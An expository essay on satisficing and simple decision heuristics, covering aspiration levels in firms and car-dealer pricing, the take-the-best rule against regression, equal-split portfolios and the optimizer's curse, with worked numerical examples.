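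The case for few samples is also weaker when one outcome is much worse than the others. Someone who draws three samples will miss an outcome with a 1% chance about 97% of the time. This hardly matters if the outcome is no worse than any other wrong answer, but the risk of a collapsed bridge justifies far more thought than the driver would give to ordinary traffic.

### Choosing the cost to fit the behaviour

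An analyst who doesn't know how long a sample takes could use the worker's numbers to justify almost any choice she makes. If she guesses without sampling, he can assume that samples are slow. If she draws one sample, he can assume that acting takes about 6 to 34 times as long as sampling, and if she draws three, about 34 to 55 times as long. He can always find a sampling time that makes her choice optimal, so he learns nothing by finding one. The same objection applies to Stigler's buyer, whose search is always the right length if the observer can pick the cost of visiting another dealer.

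The analyst can answer the objection by fixing the cost in advance, either by measuring it separately or by estimating it in one setting and using it to predict behaviour in another. The students who did sums for Caplin and colleagues failed such a check, because no single cost of effort made their stopping points optimal on both short and long lists.

Lieder and Griffiths use the assumption of optimality to generate precise models. They do not treat a good fit as proof that people are rational, and they write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that gaps between ideal and observed behaviour can reveal unknown mental limits, which researchers can then build into the next model. In a second paper, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) adds that models which assume more rationality are preferable because they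 are easier to prove wrong.

These are good reasons for a scientist to begin with an optimal model and add limits as the data require. They are less helpful to someone judging a single decision, who can't run another experiment. If the only evidence that the manager finds reading applications very tiring is that she stopped at the twelfth, her tiredness can't also justify stopping there.

### Turning down a better option

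A manager who stops reading at the twelfth application and hires that applicant doesn't know whether the ninetieth is better. Suppose instead that she has read both applications, thinks the ninetieth applicant is better in every way she cares about, and still hires the twelfth because he is good enough. She has already done the search, so neither the effort of searching nor a limit on how much she can read can explain her choice.

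In *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), the philosopher Michael Slote argues that a rational person may knowingly reject the better for the good enough, even when only her own good is at stake. Someone who has had a good lunch may decline a free snack that she knows she would enjoy, even if she is neither dieting nor busy, because she is satisfied as she is. Simon's theory does not cover this kind of choice. Slote goes beyond Simon's 1959 statement, which he quotes, that a firm with several satisfactory options "will choose the best of those known to be available."

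One might doubt that she regards the snack as a good thing at that moment, so Slote adds an example with higher stakes. The hero of a fairy tale has one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He could have asked for more and admits that he would be better off with it. Readers don't usually think him a fool, even though fairy tales are full of lessons about folly. The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the hero may fear offending whoever grants the wish or being corrupted by wealth, in which case he is choosing what is best for him. Slote accepts that some people would have such motives but sees no reason to assume that everyone does.

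Slote (2009), in *Two Views of Satisficing*, describes the opposing view, held by many economists and philosophers, that settling for less makes sense only when maximizing is impossible or when settling serves a larger plan to maximize. Schmidtz defends a version of this view. Suppose a house seller receives two firm offers at the same moment, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and she prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller offer by calling it satisfactory, because the larger one is too. Whatever makes her prefer the larger offer is also a reason to take it.

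Slote replies that rational people don't need a reason for every choice. A woman may take one blouse from her wardrobe instead of another without being able to say why. Schmidtz agrees, but thinks her choice is rational only because comparing blouses would waste her time. If she is late for a train, choosing on impulse serves her life as a whole, but deliberately wearing the blouse she thinks worse would not. He also allows that people can value moderation itself, in which case they may actually prefer the modest option.

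Many people think of practical reason as finding means to ends that a person already has. In *Satisficing and optimality*, Byron (1998) argues that theories of this kind, as philosophers usually understand them, cannot consistently allow a person to choose means that are merely satisfactory.

Schmidtz has the stronger argument about the two house offers. The snack and the wish are less clear, because it is hard to describe someone who is truly content with less and also truly thinks that more would be better for her. In one kind of case, even a maximizer must settle for less than she could have. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting one more day is always worthwhile. If he always waits, he never drinks it. He does best to pick a day, even though the next day would have been a better choice.

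People often pass over a better option without judging it to be better. Thorstad imagines a traveller who wants a hotel room for under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. If someone showed her the two rooms side by side, she would probably change her mind. Thorstad would judge her method separately from her booking, and thinks the method may have been rational even though the booking looks irrational. Simon's followers usually say that the booking is rational because a sensible method produced it. On either view, she did not knowingly refuse the better room, because she checked each room against her list and never compared the two.

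## Setting an aspiration level when the odds are unknown

The traveller who wanted a hotel room for under $150 did not know the odds or the search costs, so she could not calculate that figure. She had to start with a guess and correct it as she learned.

Simon took the idea of an aspiration level from Kurt Lewin, who set out a theory of it with colleagues in 1944. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* (van Baal, 2026) summarizes the theory, in which people choose a starting level based on their experience of similar tasks, what they think is possible, how well others do, and their own character and culture. They then judge each result against that level. Eight hits on a target is a failure for someone who aimed for ten but a success for someone who aimed for six. People usually raise their aspiration level after a success and lower it after a failure.

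Simon expected his house seller to behave in much the same way, starting with a high price and gradually adjusting it. In the version Artinger and colleagues describe, she waits for a fixed period and, if no offer meets her price, changes it by a set amount and keeps searching. She doesn't need to know any probabilities, but she must choose a starting price, a waiting time and the size of each cut. If she starts at twice what anyone will pay and cuts the price by 1% a month, she will wait nearly six years for a buyer.

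### Moving a target with results

Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their theory, a firm's new aspiration level depends on its old one, its own recent results and the recent results of other firms. A simple version is a weighted average:

new aspiration = *a* × old aspiration + *b* × own result + *c* × peers' result

The three weights add up to 1. Suppose a hotel manager aims for a monthly profit of €100,000 and gives her old target a weight of 0.5, her own result 0.3 and the average profit of nearby hotels 0.2. In the first month she earns €80,000 and nearby hotels earn an average of €90,000, so her next target is 0.5 × €100,000 + 0.3 × €80,000 + 0.2 × €90,000 = €92,000.

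| Month | Target | Own profit | Neighbours' profit | Result | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 | €80,000 | €90,000 | Missed | €92,000 |
| 2 | €92,000 | €85,000 | €90,000 | Missed | €89,500 |
| 3 | €89,500 | €92,000 | €95,000 | Met | €91,350 |

In the third month, she is satisfied with a profit that would have disappointed her in the first. Her target then rises again because both she and her neighbours exceeded it. Lewin's theory leads to a similar formula that leaves out the neighbours and moves the target part of the way towards the latest result.

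Theresa Lant tested this kind of updating in 1992 with a business game that companies use for training. Teams of MBA students and experienced managers made and sold two consumer products over several rounds, setting their own sales targets. Artinger and colleagues report that satisficing described the targets better than a model in which teams form rational expectations about their sales. A later study found the same in a financial services company. Blettner and colleagues found that news magazine publishers mostly looked at their past results and whether they had met their own goals, but paid more attention to competitors when close to bankruptcy. The weights in the formula can therefore change with a firm's situation.

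### What managers do when results fall short

In the behavioural theory of the firm, a manager who misses her target first looks for a solution close to the problem. The hotel manager might renegotiate her laundry contract. If that isn't enough, she searches more widely, perhaps by turning half the rooms into flats. She lowers the target only if the wider search fails too, because if she lowered it at the first disappointment, she would have no reason to search.

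Henrich Greve and other researchers have found that firms use aspiration levels in many decisions, including those about research spending, outsourcing and growth. It is harder to predict whether a manager who misses her target will take more risks. Suppose the hotel manager needs €90,000 and has two plans. The first is certain to bring in €85,000, and the second is equally likely to bring in €95,000 or €65,000. If she cares only about reaching the target, she should choose the second plan, even though it averages only €80,000, because the first is certain to fall short. If the first plan brought in €92,000, she would have no reason to take the risk.

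If the bank will close the hotel when profit falls below €70,000, a manager thinking mainly about survival will choose the safe plan, although she too is below her target. March and Zur Shapira argued that managers' attention shifts between a target and the point at which the firm would fail. A shortfall can therefore make one manager bolder and another more cautious, and a study that averages over both may find little effect. To predict a particular manager's choice, an observer needs to know both how far her firm is below target and how close it is to failing.

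### Several goals without a common scale

The hotel manager has one number to watch, but the economists Reinhard Selten and Heinz Sauermann developed a method for people with several goals that they cannot or will not trade off against each other. The chooser has an ordered set of possible aspiration levels for each goal. She raises a level when she can and lowers one when she must, using a ranking of her goals to decide which level to change next. When she cannot raise any level further, she takes the option that meets them all.

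Suppose an academic has three job offers:

| Offer | Salary | Research days a week | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €62,000 | 3 | 50 minutes |
| B | €66,000 | 2 | 35 minutes |
| C | €72,000 | 1 | 20 minutes |

She starts by asking for at least €60,000, one research day and a commute of no more than 50 minutes. All three offers meet these requirements. Research is most urgent to her, so she raises that level to two days, which rules out C. Salary then becomes more urgent, and she raises that level to €65,000, which rules out A. She can still tighten the commute to 40 minutes, but tightening any of the three requirements by another step after that would rule out B as well, so she accepts B.

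She never decides how many euros a research day is worth. However, the result depends on the order in which she raises her levels. If she had asked for a third research day before asking for more money, she would have ended up with A. She still has to compare her goals, but she does so by judging which is more urgent at each step, which she may find easier.

Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe tested part of this idea in 2012 by tracking people's eye movements as they chose among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model in which people set a separate minimum for each feature predicted their behaviour much better than one in which they added up the value of all the features. After finding a packet that met every minimum, people checked a little more information before stopping. The model's minimums were fixed, so the experiment supports separate standards but doesn't test Selten's account of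 how those standards change.

### How car dealers find a price

A researcher shopping for a car at the world's largest BMW dealership for used cars noticed two almost identical cars, both 20 months old with the same mileage. One was over 10% cheaper. To find out how this could happen, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, studied used-car prices in Germany and interviewed dealers. They found that 97% of 628 dealers used an aspiration level to set prices.

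An earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, describes the method in detail. Artinger and Gigerenzer followed two BMW models on a large online marketplace for 15 months. They compared each car with others that matched it on 27 features, including rounded mileage and whether the buyer could get a warranty. The table shows the three main patterns, with starting prices on a scale from 0% (the price of the cheapest matching car) to 100% (the price of the most expensive).

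| What the dealer did | Share of dealers | Share of cars | Average starting price | Time before a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the price at regular intervals | 51% | 64% | 47% | 24 days |
| Cut the price at shortening intervals | 27% | 31% | 51% | 47 days, then 40, then 37 |
| Never changed the price | 19% | 3% | 38% | None |

The 97% figure includes the 19% of dealers who set one price and kept it. The other 78% held their price and then cut it, as Simon's rule requires. The average starting price was slightly below the middle of the range, so it was "high" only compared with the cheapest matching car. Dealers who changed their prices cut them by an average of 3.4% at a time.

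The interviews support this account. Of 55 dealers, 88% said they reviewed prices after a fixed interval. When Artinger and Gigerenzer asked them to rate nine explanations for holding a price steady, the dealers rated only two highly, searching for the right price and choosing psychologically attractive figures. They gave low ratings to the standard economic explanations, such as the cost of changing a price or the fear that buyers would see a price cut as a sign of poor quality.

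A dealer who uses this rule will sometimes offer two identical cars at different prices, which Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox". Suppose he prices a car at €25,000 and cuts the price by 3.4% after 24 days. If an identical car arrives on day 20, he prices it at €25,000 too. Four days later, the first car drops to €24,150, and for the next 20 days it is €850 cheaper than the second. For 14% of the cars in the study, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day.

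#### Fitting the rule to the local market

A dealer learns about his price from each buyer who looks at a car and leaves without buying it. Suppose that at a realistic price, one interested buyer in ten would take the car. The chance that 22 buyers in a row would refuse it is then about 10%, so after 22 refusals he has good reason to think that the price is too high. This takes about three weeks if he sees one interested buyer a day, and about six if he sees one every other day.

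Dealers' waiting times varied in the direction this reasoning predicts. They held prices for about 3% less time for each additional competitor in the region, and likewise for each additional 100 inhabitants per square kilometre. They waited about 1% longer for each additional €1,000 of regional income per person, perhaps because richer buyers would pay more. Official BMW partners waited about 20% longer than other dealers.

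According to the summary of the 2025 paper, dealers adapt all three parts of the rule to local conditions. In the earlier version's statistical analysis, though, neither the starting price nor the size of the cuts varied reliably with the local market. Waiting times did, but local conditions accounted for only about 3% of the variation between dealers. This is evidence that dealers adjust their waiting times sensibly, but most of the differences between them have some other cause.

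#### Whether the rule earned more

Artinger and Gigerenzer compared the dealers' rule with the best strategy in the economist Hal Varian's 1980 model, in which some buyers always find the cheapest offer and others buy without comparing prices. If a seller's price were predictable, a competitor could undercut it slightly and win all the buyers who compare prices. In equilibrium, where no seller can gain by changing strategy alone, each seller therefore picks prices at random within a range.

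The model described the overall market well. It correctly predicted that the average price and the spread of prices would rise with the number of matching cars on offer. But it did not describe how dealers set their prices. Random pricing should produce about as many increases as cuts, while 97% of the dealers' price changes were cuts.

Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers made an average profit of 18% per car, compared with 7% for random pricing. They call this "first evidence" that the rule can earn more, but the comparison has clear weaknesses. They did not know what buyers paid, so they used the last price posted before a car disappeared from the website. They also had no dealers who priced at random, so they calculated the profit from random pricing with a formula. One input to the formula is the most that any buyer would pay for each type of car, which they set at the highest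 last price they had seen. This choice favoured random pricing, but errors in the estimated costs or share of bargain hunters could still have affected the gap. The result makes it plausible that the dealers' rule beats random pricing, but other strategies might beat both.

### Buyers who get used to high prices

Buyers adjust their standards too. In van Baal's experiment, 428 people from a German consumer panel shopped for unnamed products in eight simulated markets. They knew each product's resale price and the cost of each visit to a seller. Before the first visit, and after each refusal, they stated the most they would pay. Participants who kept more of their money had a better chance of winning a €20 voucher.

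Buyers moved their limits towards the lowest price they had found. They raised their limits by about 35 cents for each euro that price was above the limit, and lowered them by about 78 cents for each euro it was below. They also lowered their limits slightly from one seller to the next. By van Baal's estimates, a buyer with a limit of €200 will raise it to about €207 if the lowest price she finds is €240, and lower it to about €162 if that price is €160.

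The evidence is strong that limits move in both directions, but weaker that they fall faster than they rise. Raising a limit may also be rational, because buyers who don't know what sellers charge learn from each price, and a high one is a reason to expect more high ones. The adjustment rule fitted the data better than a simple model of such learning, though van Baal does not regard this as a conclusive test.

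A buyer's idea of a good price depends partly on the sellers she happens to visit. If they all overcharge, she becomes willing to pay more. Competition protects her because a single cheap seller can lower the price she will accept.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Economists and psychologists disagree about whether rules like these are good ways to decide. Artinger and colleagues trace the disagreement to two research traditions that both began with Simon's 1955 paper but have had little contact since. Their review found that satisficing is typically worse than optimization under risk but often effective under uncertainty.

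Researchers in the first tradition study risk. They work out the best choice and treat an aspiration level as a change to the chooser's preferences. In one early model, she cares only about avoiding bankruptcy. Satisficing typically looks like a mistake under risk if she doesn't have to search, because she treats every option above her level as equally good even though she could have calculated which was best.

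Researchers in the second tradition study uncertainty, along with problems too large to solve exactly. They often begin by observing which simple rules experienced people use, then test those rules against more complicated ones. The simple rule sometimes performs better, because a method that estimates the unknown odds may estimate them badly.

Whether taxi drivers do well to stop at a fixed target depends on how well they can predict their earnings. In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested that drivers go home once they have earned a target amount for the day. If drivers can tell in the morning that the whole day will be busy, this habit loses them money, because they work the fewest hours on the days when hourly earnings are highest. But in a 2020 study, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs found that a driver's hourly earnings were barely predictable. If drivers can predict almost nothing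 about the afternoon from a good morning, they lose little by stopping at a target. Most drivers' shifts fitted a simple rule of stopping at either a fixed income or a fixed number of hours. Some drivers may still be able to predict their earnings better than the researchers could, for example if they know about a concert that evening.

Satisficing is often effective, but it can fail. In 1986, Ulrich Witt simulated a market in which some firms maximized expected profit, some set prices by an aspiration level, and some repeated what had worked before. Neither the maximizers nor the satisficers had a general advantage, and which kind of firm survived depended strongly on the starting conditions.

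### Standards that sink

An aspiration level that adjusts to results can hide a slow decline. Suppose the hotel manager ignores her neighbours and sets each new target halfway between her old target and her latest profit. If profit falls by €1,000 every month, her target soon settles about €2,000 above it and falls at the same rate. After two years, her monthly profit is €24,000 lower than at the start but only €2,000 below her target. If she puts small misses down to bad luck, she will not look for the cause of the decline.

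A manager is sometimes right to lower her target. If the town's main employer has closed, the old profit may be out of reach, and insisting on it could waste money on hopeless schemes. But the formula lowers the target by the same amount whether the town has lost its visitors or the hotel has become dirty. Someone judging her decision to stop looking for improvements therefore needs to know why the target fell, as well as whether she met it.

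Comparing her hotel with others can help her tell the two apart, but only if the others are well run. Suppose she returns to her original formula and starts again with a target of €100,000. She earns €80,000 every month, while her neighbours earn €70,000. Her target falls to €88,000, then €82,000, then €79,000. In the fourth month she meets it and stops looking for improvements, although her profit hasn't changed. If her neighbours had earned €90,000 instead, her target would have settled at about €84,000, and she would have kept looking.

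## Choosing how much information to use

A chooser with an aspiration level knows when to stop looking for more options. She also has to decide how much to find out about each one. She may judge better with less information, but only in some settings, as Todd and Gigerenzer argue.

### A simple rule in the right place

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon imagined an animal whose only need is food. Heaps of food lie at random points in a branching maze, and the animal can see only a few steps ahead. It has no map and never compares routes. It wanders at random until it sees food, then walks over and eats.

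Suppose that each step brings 27 new points into view, and that the animal starves if it sees no food within 100 steps. If one point in 1,000 holds food, its chance of starving before the next meal is 0.999<sup>2,700</sup>, or about 7%. The chance is almost zero if one point in 100 holds food, and 76% if only one in 10,000 does. How well the animal's rule works therefore depends on how common food is. A cleverer animal would do little better, because randomly placed food has no pattern to learn.

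In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) complained that most psychologists had remembered Simon's point about limited minds but forgotten his point about environments. They programmed a simple rule and tested it against standard statistical methods on real data.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person doesn't know the answer but knows some cues, which are facts that hint at it. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it differs between the two. For example, when only one of two cities has a football team in the top league, that city is larger 87% of the time.

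1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she chooses that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she considers the cue with the highest validity.
3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, as far as she knows, she stops and chooses the city that has it.
4. Otherwise, she moves on to the next cue. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

Here is the rule applied to Hamburg and Cologne, using the data that Gigerenzer and Goldstein printed:

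| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | No | No |
| Has hosted an exposition | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 87% | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 78% | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 77% | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | Not checked | Not checked |

She stops at the fifth cue and correctly chooses Hamburg, which had about 1.65 million inhabitants to Cologne's 950,000. The licence plates would have pointed to Cologne, but she never considers them. If she had counted the positive answers to all nine cues in the study, she would have found five for each city and had to guess.

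The rule gets Essen and Dortmund wrong. The first two cues don't distinguish between them, and the third points to Dortmund because it has the football team, but Essen has slightly more people.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein saw a close parallel between take-the-best and satisficing, because the person stops at the first cue that separates the cities, much as the house seller stops at the first acceptable offer. But the house seller limits how many options she sees, while the person using take-the-best limits how much information she uses to compare two options she already has.

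#### The contest with regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rule on all 3,403 pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. They simulated people who had heard of different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them. They compared the rule mainly with multiple regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits the known populations and then adds up the results.

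| Method | Average number of facts looked up | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 5.9 | 65.8% |
| Same rule with cues in random order | 5.6 | 64.7% |
| Counting positive cues | 20 | 65.6% |
| Multiple regression | 20 | 65.7% |
| Positive cues minus negative cues | 20 | 62.1% |

Take-the-best performed as well as regression while using less than a third of the information. However, Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the same cities they used in the test, and they gave take-the-best its cues in the correct order. The contest therefore tested how well each method could summarize known facts rather than predict new ones.

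Much of the success also came from the first step, choosing the familiar city when only one of the two was familiar. In a survey of 26 Chicago students, the cities they had heard of were larger than the ones they hadn't in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who has heard of half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition for about half the pairs and guess the rest, so she is right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of the time. If she had heard of every city but still knew nothing else, she would be right only 50% of the time. American students did answer slightly more questions correctly about German cities than about American ones.

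*Models of Fast and Frugal Inference* (Gigerenzer, 1997) describes a comparison of take-the-best and regression on eight data sets in which recognition could not help, including death rates in Los Angeles districts and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Take-the-best matched regression on four sets, did worse by one or two percentage points on two, and did worse by six and nine points on the other two.

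Gigerenzer also summarizes a proof by Laura Martignon and colleagues that explains why the rule does well in one kind of environment. Suppose the best cue should get a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. All the later cues together can never outweigh an earlier one, so someone who adds them up reaches the same answer as someone who stops at the first difference. Adding up all the cues helps more when there are many cues for few cases, as with the 15 cues for 20 Los Angeles districts.

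### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two simple rules, take-the-best and counting, have predicted new cases better than regression, especially when the methods had few examples to learn from.

Suppose a café owner wants to predict how many lunches she will sell each day. Her true averages from Monday to Friday are 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, but she doesn't know this. Sales on a given day vary around that day's average with a standard deviation of 20. She could use one overall average for every day or work out a separate average for each weekday.

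Statisticians split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's average prediction would be if she could repeat it with many different samples of past sales. Variance is how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in sales that no method can predict, which here is 20² = 400.

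The overall average is biased because it ignores the weekday. On Fridays, for example, it is 10 lunches too low on average. Over the five days, the squared bias averages (100 + 25 + 0 + 25 + 100)/5 = 50. The separate averages are unbiased, but each is based on only a fifth of her records, so its variance is five times as large.

| Weeks of records | One average for all days | Separate averages |
|---|---|---|
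| 2 | 50 + 40 + 400 = 490 | 0 + 200 + 400 = 600 |
| 4 | 50 + 20 + 400 = 470 | 0 + 100 + 400 = 500 |
| 16 | 50 + 5 + 400 = 455 | 0 + 25 + 400 = 425 |
| 52 | 50 + 2 + 400 = 452 | 0 + 8 + 400 = 408 |

She predicts better by ignoring the weekday for the first six weeks, and by using it after that. Both methods are easy to calculate, so someone much better at arithmetic would face the same choice with the same four weeks of records.

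The three parts add up this way only for squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that bias and variance combine differently when an answer is simply right or wrong, as in the city questions. The café example therefore illustrates why take-the-best can succeed but doesn't predict exactly when it will.

### Splitting money equally

An investor can split her money equally among the available assets without estimating anything, or she can calculate the mix with the best balance of risk and return. The calculation requires her to estimate each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. That is 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates for 25 assets, and 1,325 for 50.

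In 2009, the finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the equal split with 14 versions of the calculation on seven sets of data. They judged each method on months later than any data it used, measuring risk-adjusted return in two ways and the amount of trading required. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split.

They then used figures typical of the US stock market to work out how much data the calculation would need to outperform an equal split. The investor would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of past returns for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors usually work with about ten years of data. Even if she had centuries of records, the older ones might describe companies and markets that no longer exist.

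This result doesn't show that the equal split is the best possible rule, because DeMiguel and colleagues tested only particular calculations. Many researchers have since turned to methods that look for the least risky mix without estimating average returns. An investor who splits her money equally must also decide which assets to include.

### The optimizer's curse

Errors in estimates also mean that someone who compares many options and picks the one that looks best tends to choose an option whose value she has overestimated, even if her estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

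Suppose every option is really worth 0, and her estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will look worth 0.85, the best-looking of ten 1.54, and the best-looking of a hundred 2.51. Her disappointment grows with the number of options because each one adds another chance of a large overestimate.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value can never expect it to turn out better than estimated. Her estimate for that option is at least as high as her estimate for the truly best option. Since the estimate for the truly best option is right on average, the average estimate for her pick must be at least as high as the best option's true value, and her pick can't be worth more than that.

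The problem is smaller when the options differ widely in value. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. The chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. They originally reported 0.22, but corrected the figure in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation. If the options are worth −3, 0 and 3, she almost always picks the best one, and her average disappointment falls to 0.07. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share errors, for example because they all depend on one forecast of the oil price.

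The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse leads people to expect too much from the option they choose, not to choose badly. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option that looks best is still the best bet. But the excess optimism can do harm when a decision-maker also has the choice of doing nothing. Suppose every option costs 1 and is really worth 0. If she goes ahead whenever the best one looks worth more than 1, she wastes her money 40% of the time with three options, 82% with ten, and almost always with a hundred. A similar danger arises when developers train an AI system to maximize an imperfect reward score.

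#### Correcting for the curse

She can avoid the disappointment by shrinking her estimates, which means moving each one towards the average value of such options. Eric Rasmusen, an economist, explains that shrinking an estimate always reduces its variance, and this can reduce the total error even though it adds some bias. If the average value is 0, she should multiply each estimate by

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

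Now suppose the true values do vary, following a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, she should halve every estimate.

| Number of options | Best-looking option's estimate | Its estimate after shrinking | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

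On average, she gets what she expects. More options don't harm her, and she gains from them as long as the improvement outweighs the time and effort of looking at them. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to be sceptical of estimates, but not by itself a reason to stop searching.

Shrinking can also change which option she should choose. Suppose she estimates that plan A is worth 2, with an error of 0.5, and that plan B is worth 3, with an error of 2. She should multiply the first estimate by 0.8 and the second by 0.2, which gives 1.6 for A and 0.6 for B. She should therefore choose A, even though her original estimate for B was higher.

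To shrink her estimates correctly, she must know the average value of such options, how much their values vary, and how large her errors are. If she believes the errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, she will expect 2.80 from the best-looking of a hundred options but get 1.12 on average.

She must also know whether the noisier estimates belong to better or worse options. For example, if small hospitals have both less reliable statistics and worse results, she should shrink their figures towards a lower average. Chen (2022) warns in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* that the usual methods assume no such connection, that the data contradict this assumption, and that shrinking may do harm when the assumption is wrong.

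Ben-Haim doubts that a decision-maker will always know the necessary probabilities. One alternative he describes is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that can withstand the largest error, relative to its typical error, without falling below that minimum. Suppose plan A has an estimated value of 2 and a typical error of 0.5, while plan B has an estimated value of 3 and a typical error of 2. If she needs at least 1, A can withstand twice its typical error and B can withstand only its typical error, so she chooses A. If she needs at least 1.8, A can withstand 0.4 times its typical error and B can withstand 0.6 times, so she chooses B. This form of satisficing takes account of unreliable estimates, but she still needs a rough idea of how unreliable each one is.

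### Objections to simple rules

Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed in their contest that people use take-the-best. When Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks tested this in 2003, only about a third of their participants followed all of the rule's steps. Many kept gathering information after finding a cue that should have settled the question. One possible defence is that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed the rule for facts people recall from memory, not facts an experimenter provides.

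More evidence supports the first step. In tests that Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite, people who recognized only one city chose it at least 90% of the time, even after learning facts that counted against it. But Katsikopoulos and Lan (2011), in *Herbert Simon's spell on judgment and decision making*, note that some researchers think people rely on recognition only under narrow conditions.

It can be hard to tell whether an expert uses such a rule. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite reports that doctors, teachers and other professionals say they use about seven criteria, while experiments suggest that they often use only one. They point out that both could be true if experts know many cues but decide each case using a single one.

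Other critics accept that simple rules work but disagree about why. In *Fast, frugal, and rational* (2003), Chater, Oaksford and colleagues argue that the standard theory of rational inference can explain the rules' success. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and simple counting are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner combines prior beliefs with data. The rules correspond to prior beliefs so strong that no amount of data could change the relative importance of the cues. Ordinary regression is at the other extreme, with no prior beliefs about the cues' weights. In their simulations, prior beliefs of intermediate strength always did best.

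The café owner can also give the weekday partial weight. With four weeks of records, her best prediction for Friday is the overall average moved about 38% of the way towards the Friday average. If she does the same for every weekday, her average squared error is 451, compared with 470 if she ignores the weekday and 500 if she relies on it completely. With 16 weeks of records, the best adjustment is 71% of the way, which gives an error of 419, compared with 455 if she ignores the weekday and 425 if she relies on it completely.

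She does better by giving the weekday less weight than by ignoring it. This agrees with a result by the statistician I. J. Good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good showed that someone who reasons perfectly from well-defined probabilities cannot expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. The encyclopedia notes exceptions, including dealings with other people who respond to what the decision-maker knows.

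So ignoring information is usually second best in principle. But to find the right compromise, the café owner needs to know how much sales differ between weekdays and how noisy they are. If she moved 90% of the way with only four weeks of records, her error would be 485, which is worse than if she had ignored the weekday. A more capable person with the same records could reduce her error by choosing better weights, but only if she had some way of learning them.

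People who use a simple rule must also choose which one to use. Katsikopoulos and Lan describe a 2010 exchange in which Andreas Glöckner and colleagues objected that nobody had specified how people select a heuristic. Julian Marewski replied that their own theory couldn't explain this either, and Glöckner's group answered that it didn't need to. Katsikopoulos and Lan saw little progress in the argument.

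The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no single simple rule for weighting cues predicts well on all the common test data sets, although for almost every data set some such rule does. A decision-maker has to choose a rule before she knows which one will predict well. If she tries 50 rules on a few past cases and keeps the most successful one, she will probably overestimate how well it predicts, because some of its success is likely to be luck.

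### Signs that a simple rule no longer fits

A rule can succeed for a reason its user hasn't noticed. In an early version of their contest, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested a rule that starts with whichever cue settled the previous question. It beat its rivals by about ten percentage points. They then realized they had presented the pairs in order, comparing the largest city with all the others, then the second largest, and so on, so a cue that had just worked for a city was likely to work for it again. When they shuffled the pairs, the advantage disappeared.

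The clearest warning that a rule may no longer work is a drop in its success rate. Suppose someone relies on a cue that has been right 87% of the time, and it is right in only 27 of the next 40 cases. If the cue were still as reliable as before, a result that bad would happen only about once in a thousand times, so she should stop trusting it until she knows what went wrong. A few mistakes in a row would be much weaker evidence.

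She may also see the cause before the results get worse. Recognition is a good guide to quality only if better things tend to become better known. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention Benetton, whose advertisements aimed to make people recognize the brand without telling them anything about its clothes. Once companies can buy recognition, a shopper who trusts familiar names may just be choosing the brand with the largest advertising budget. Similarly, a manager who hires on the strength of one qualification should expect it to become less informative once applicants know about it.

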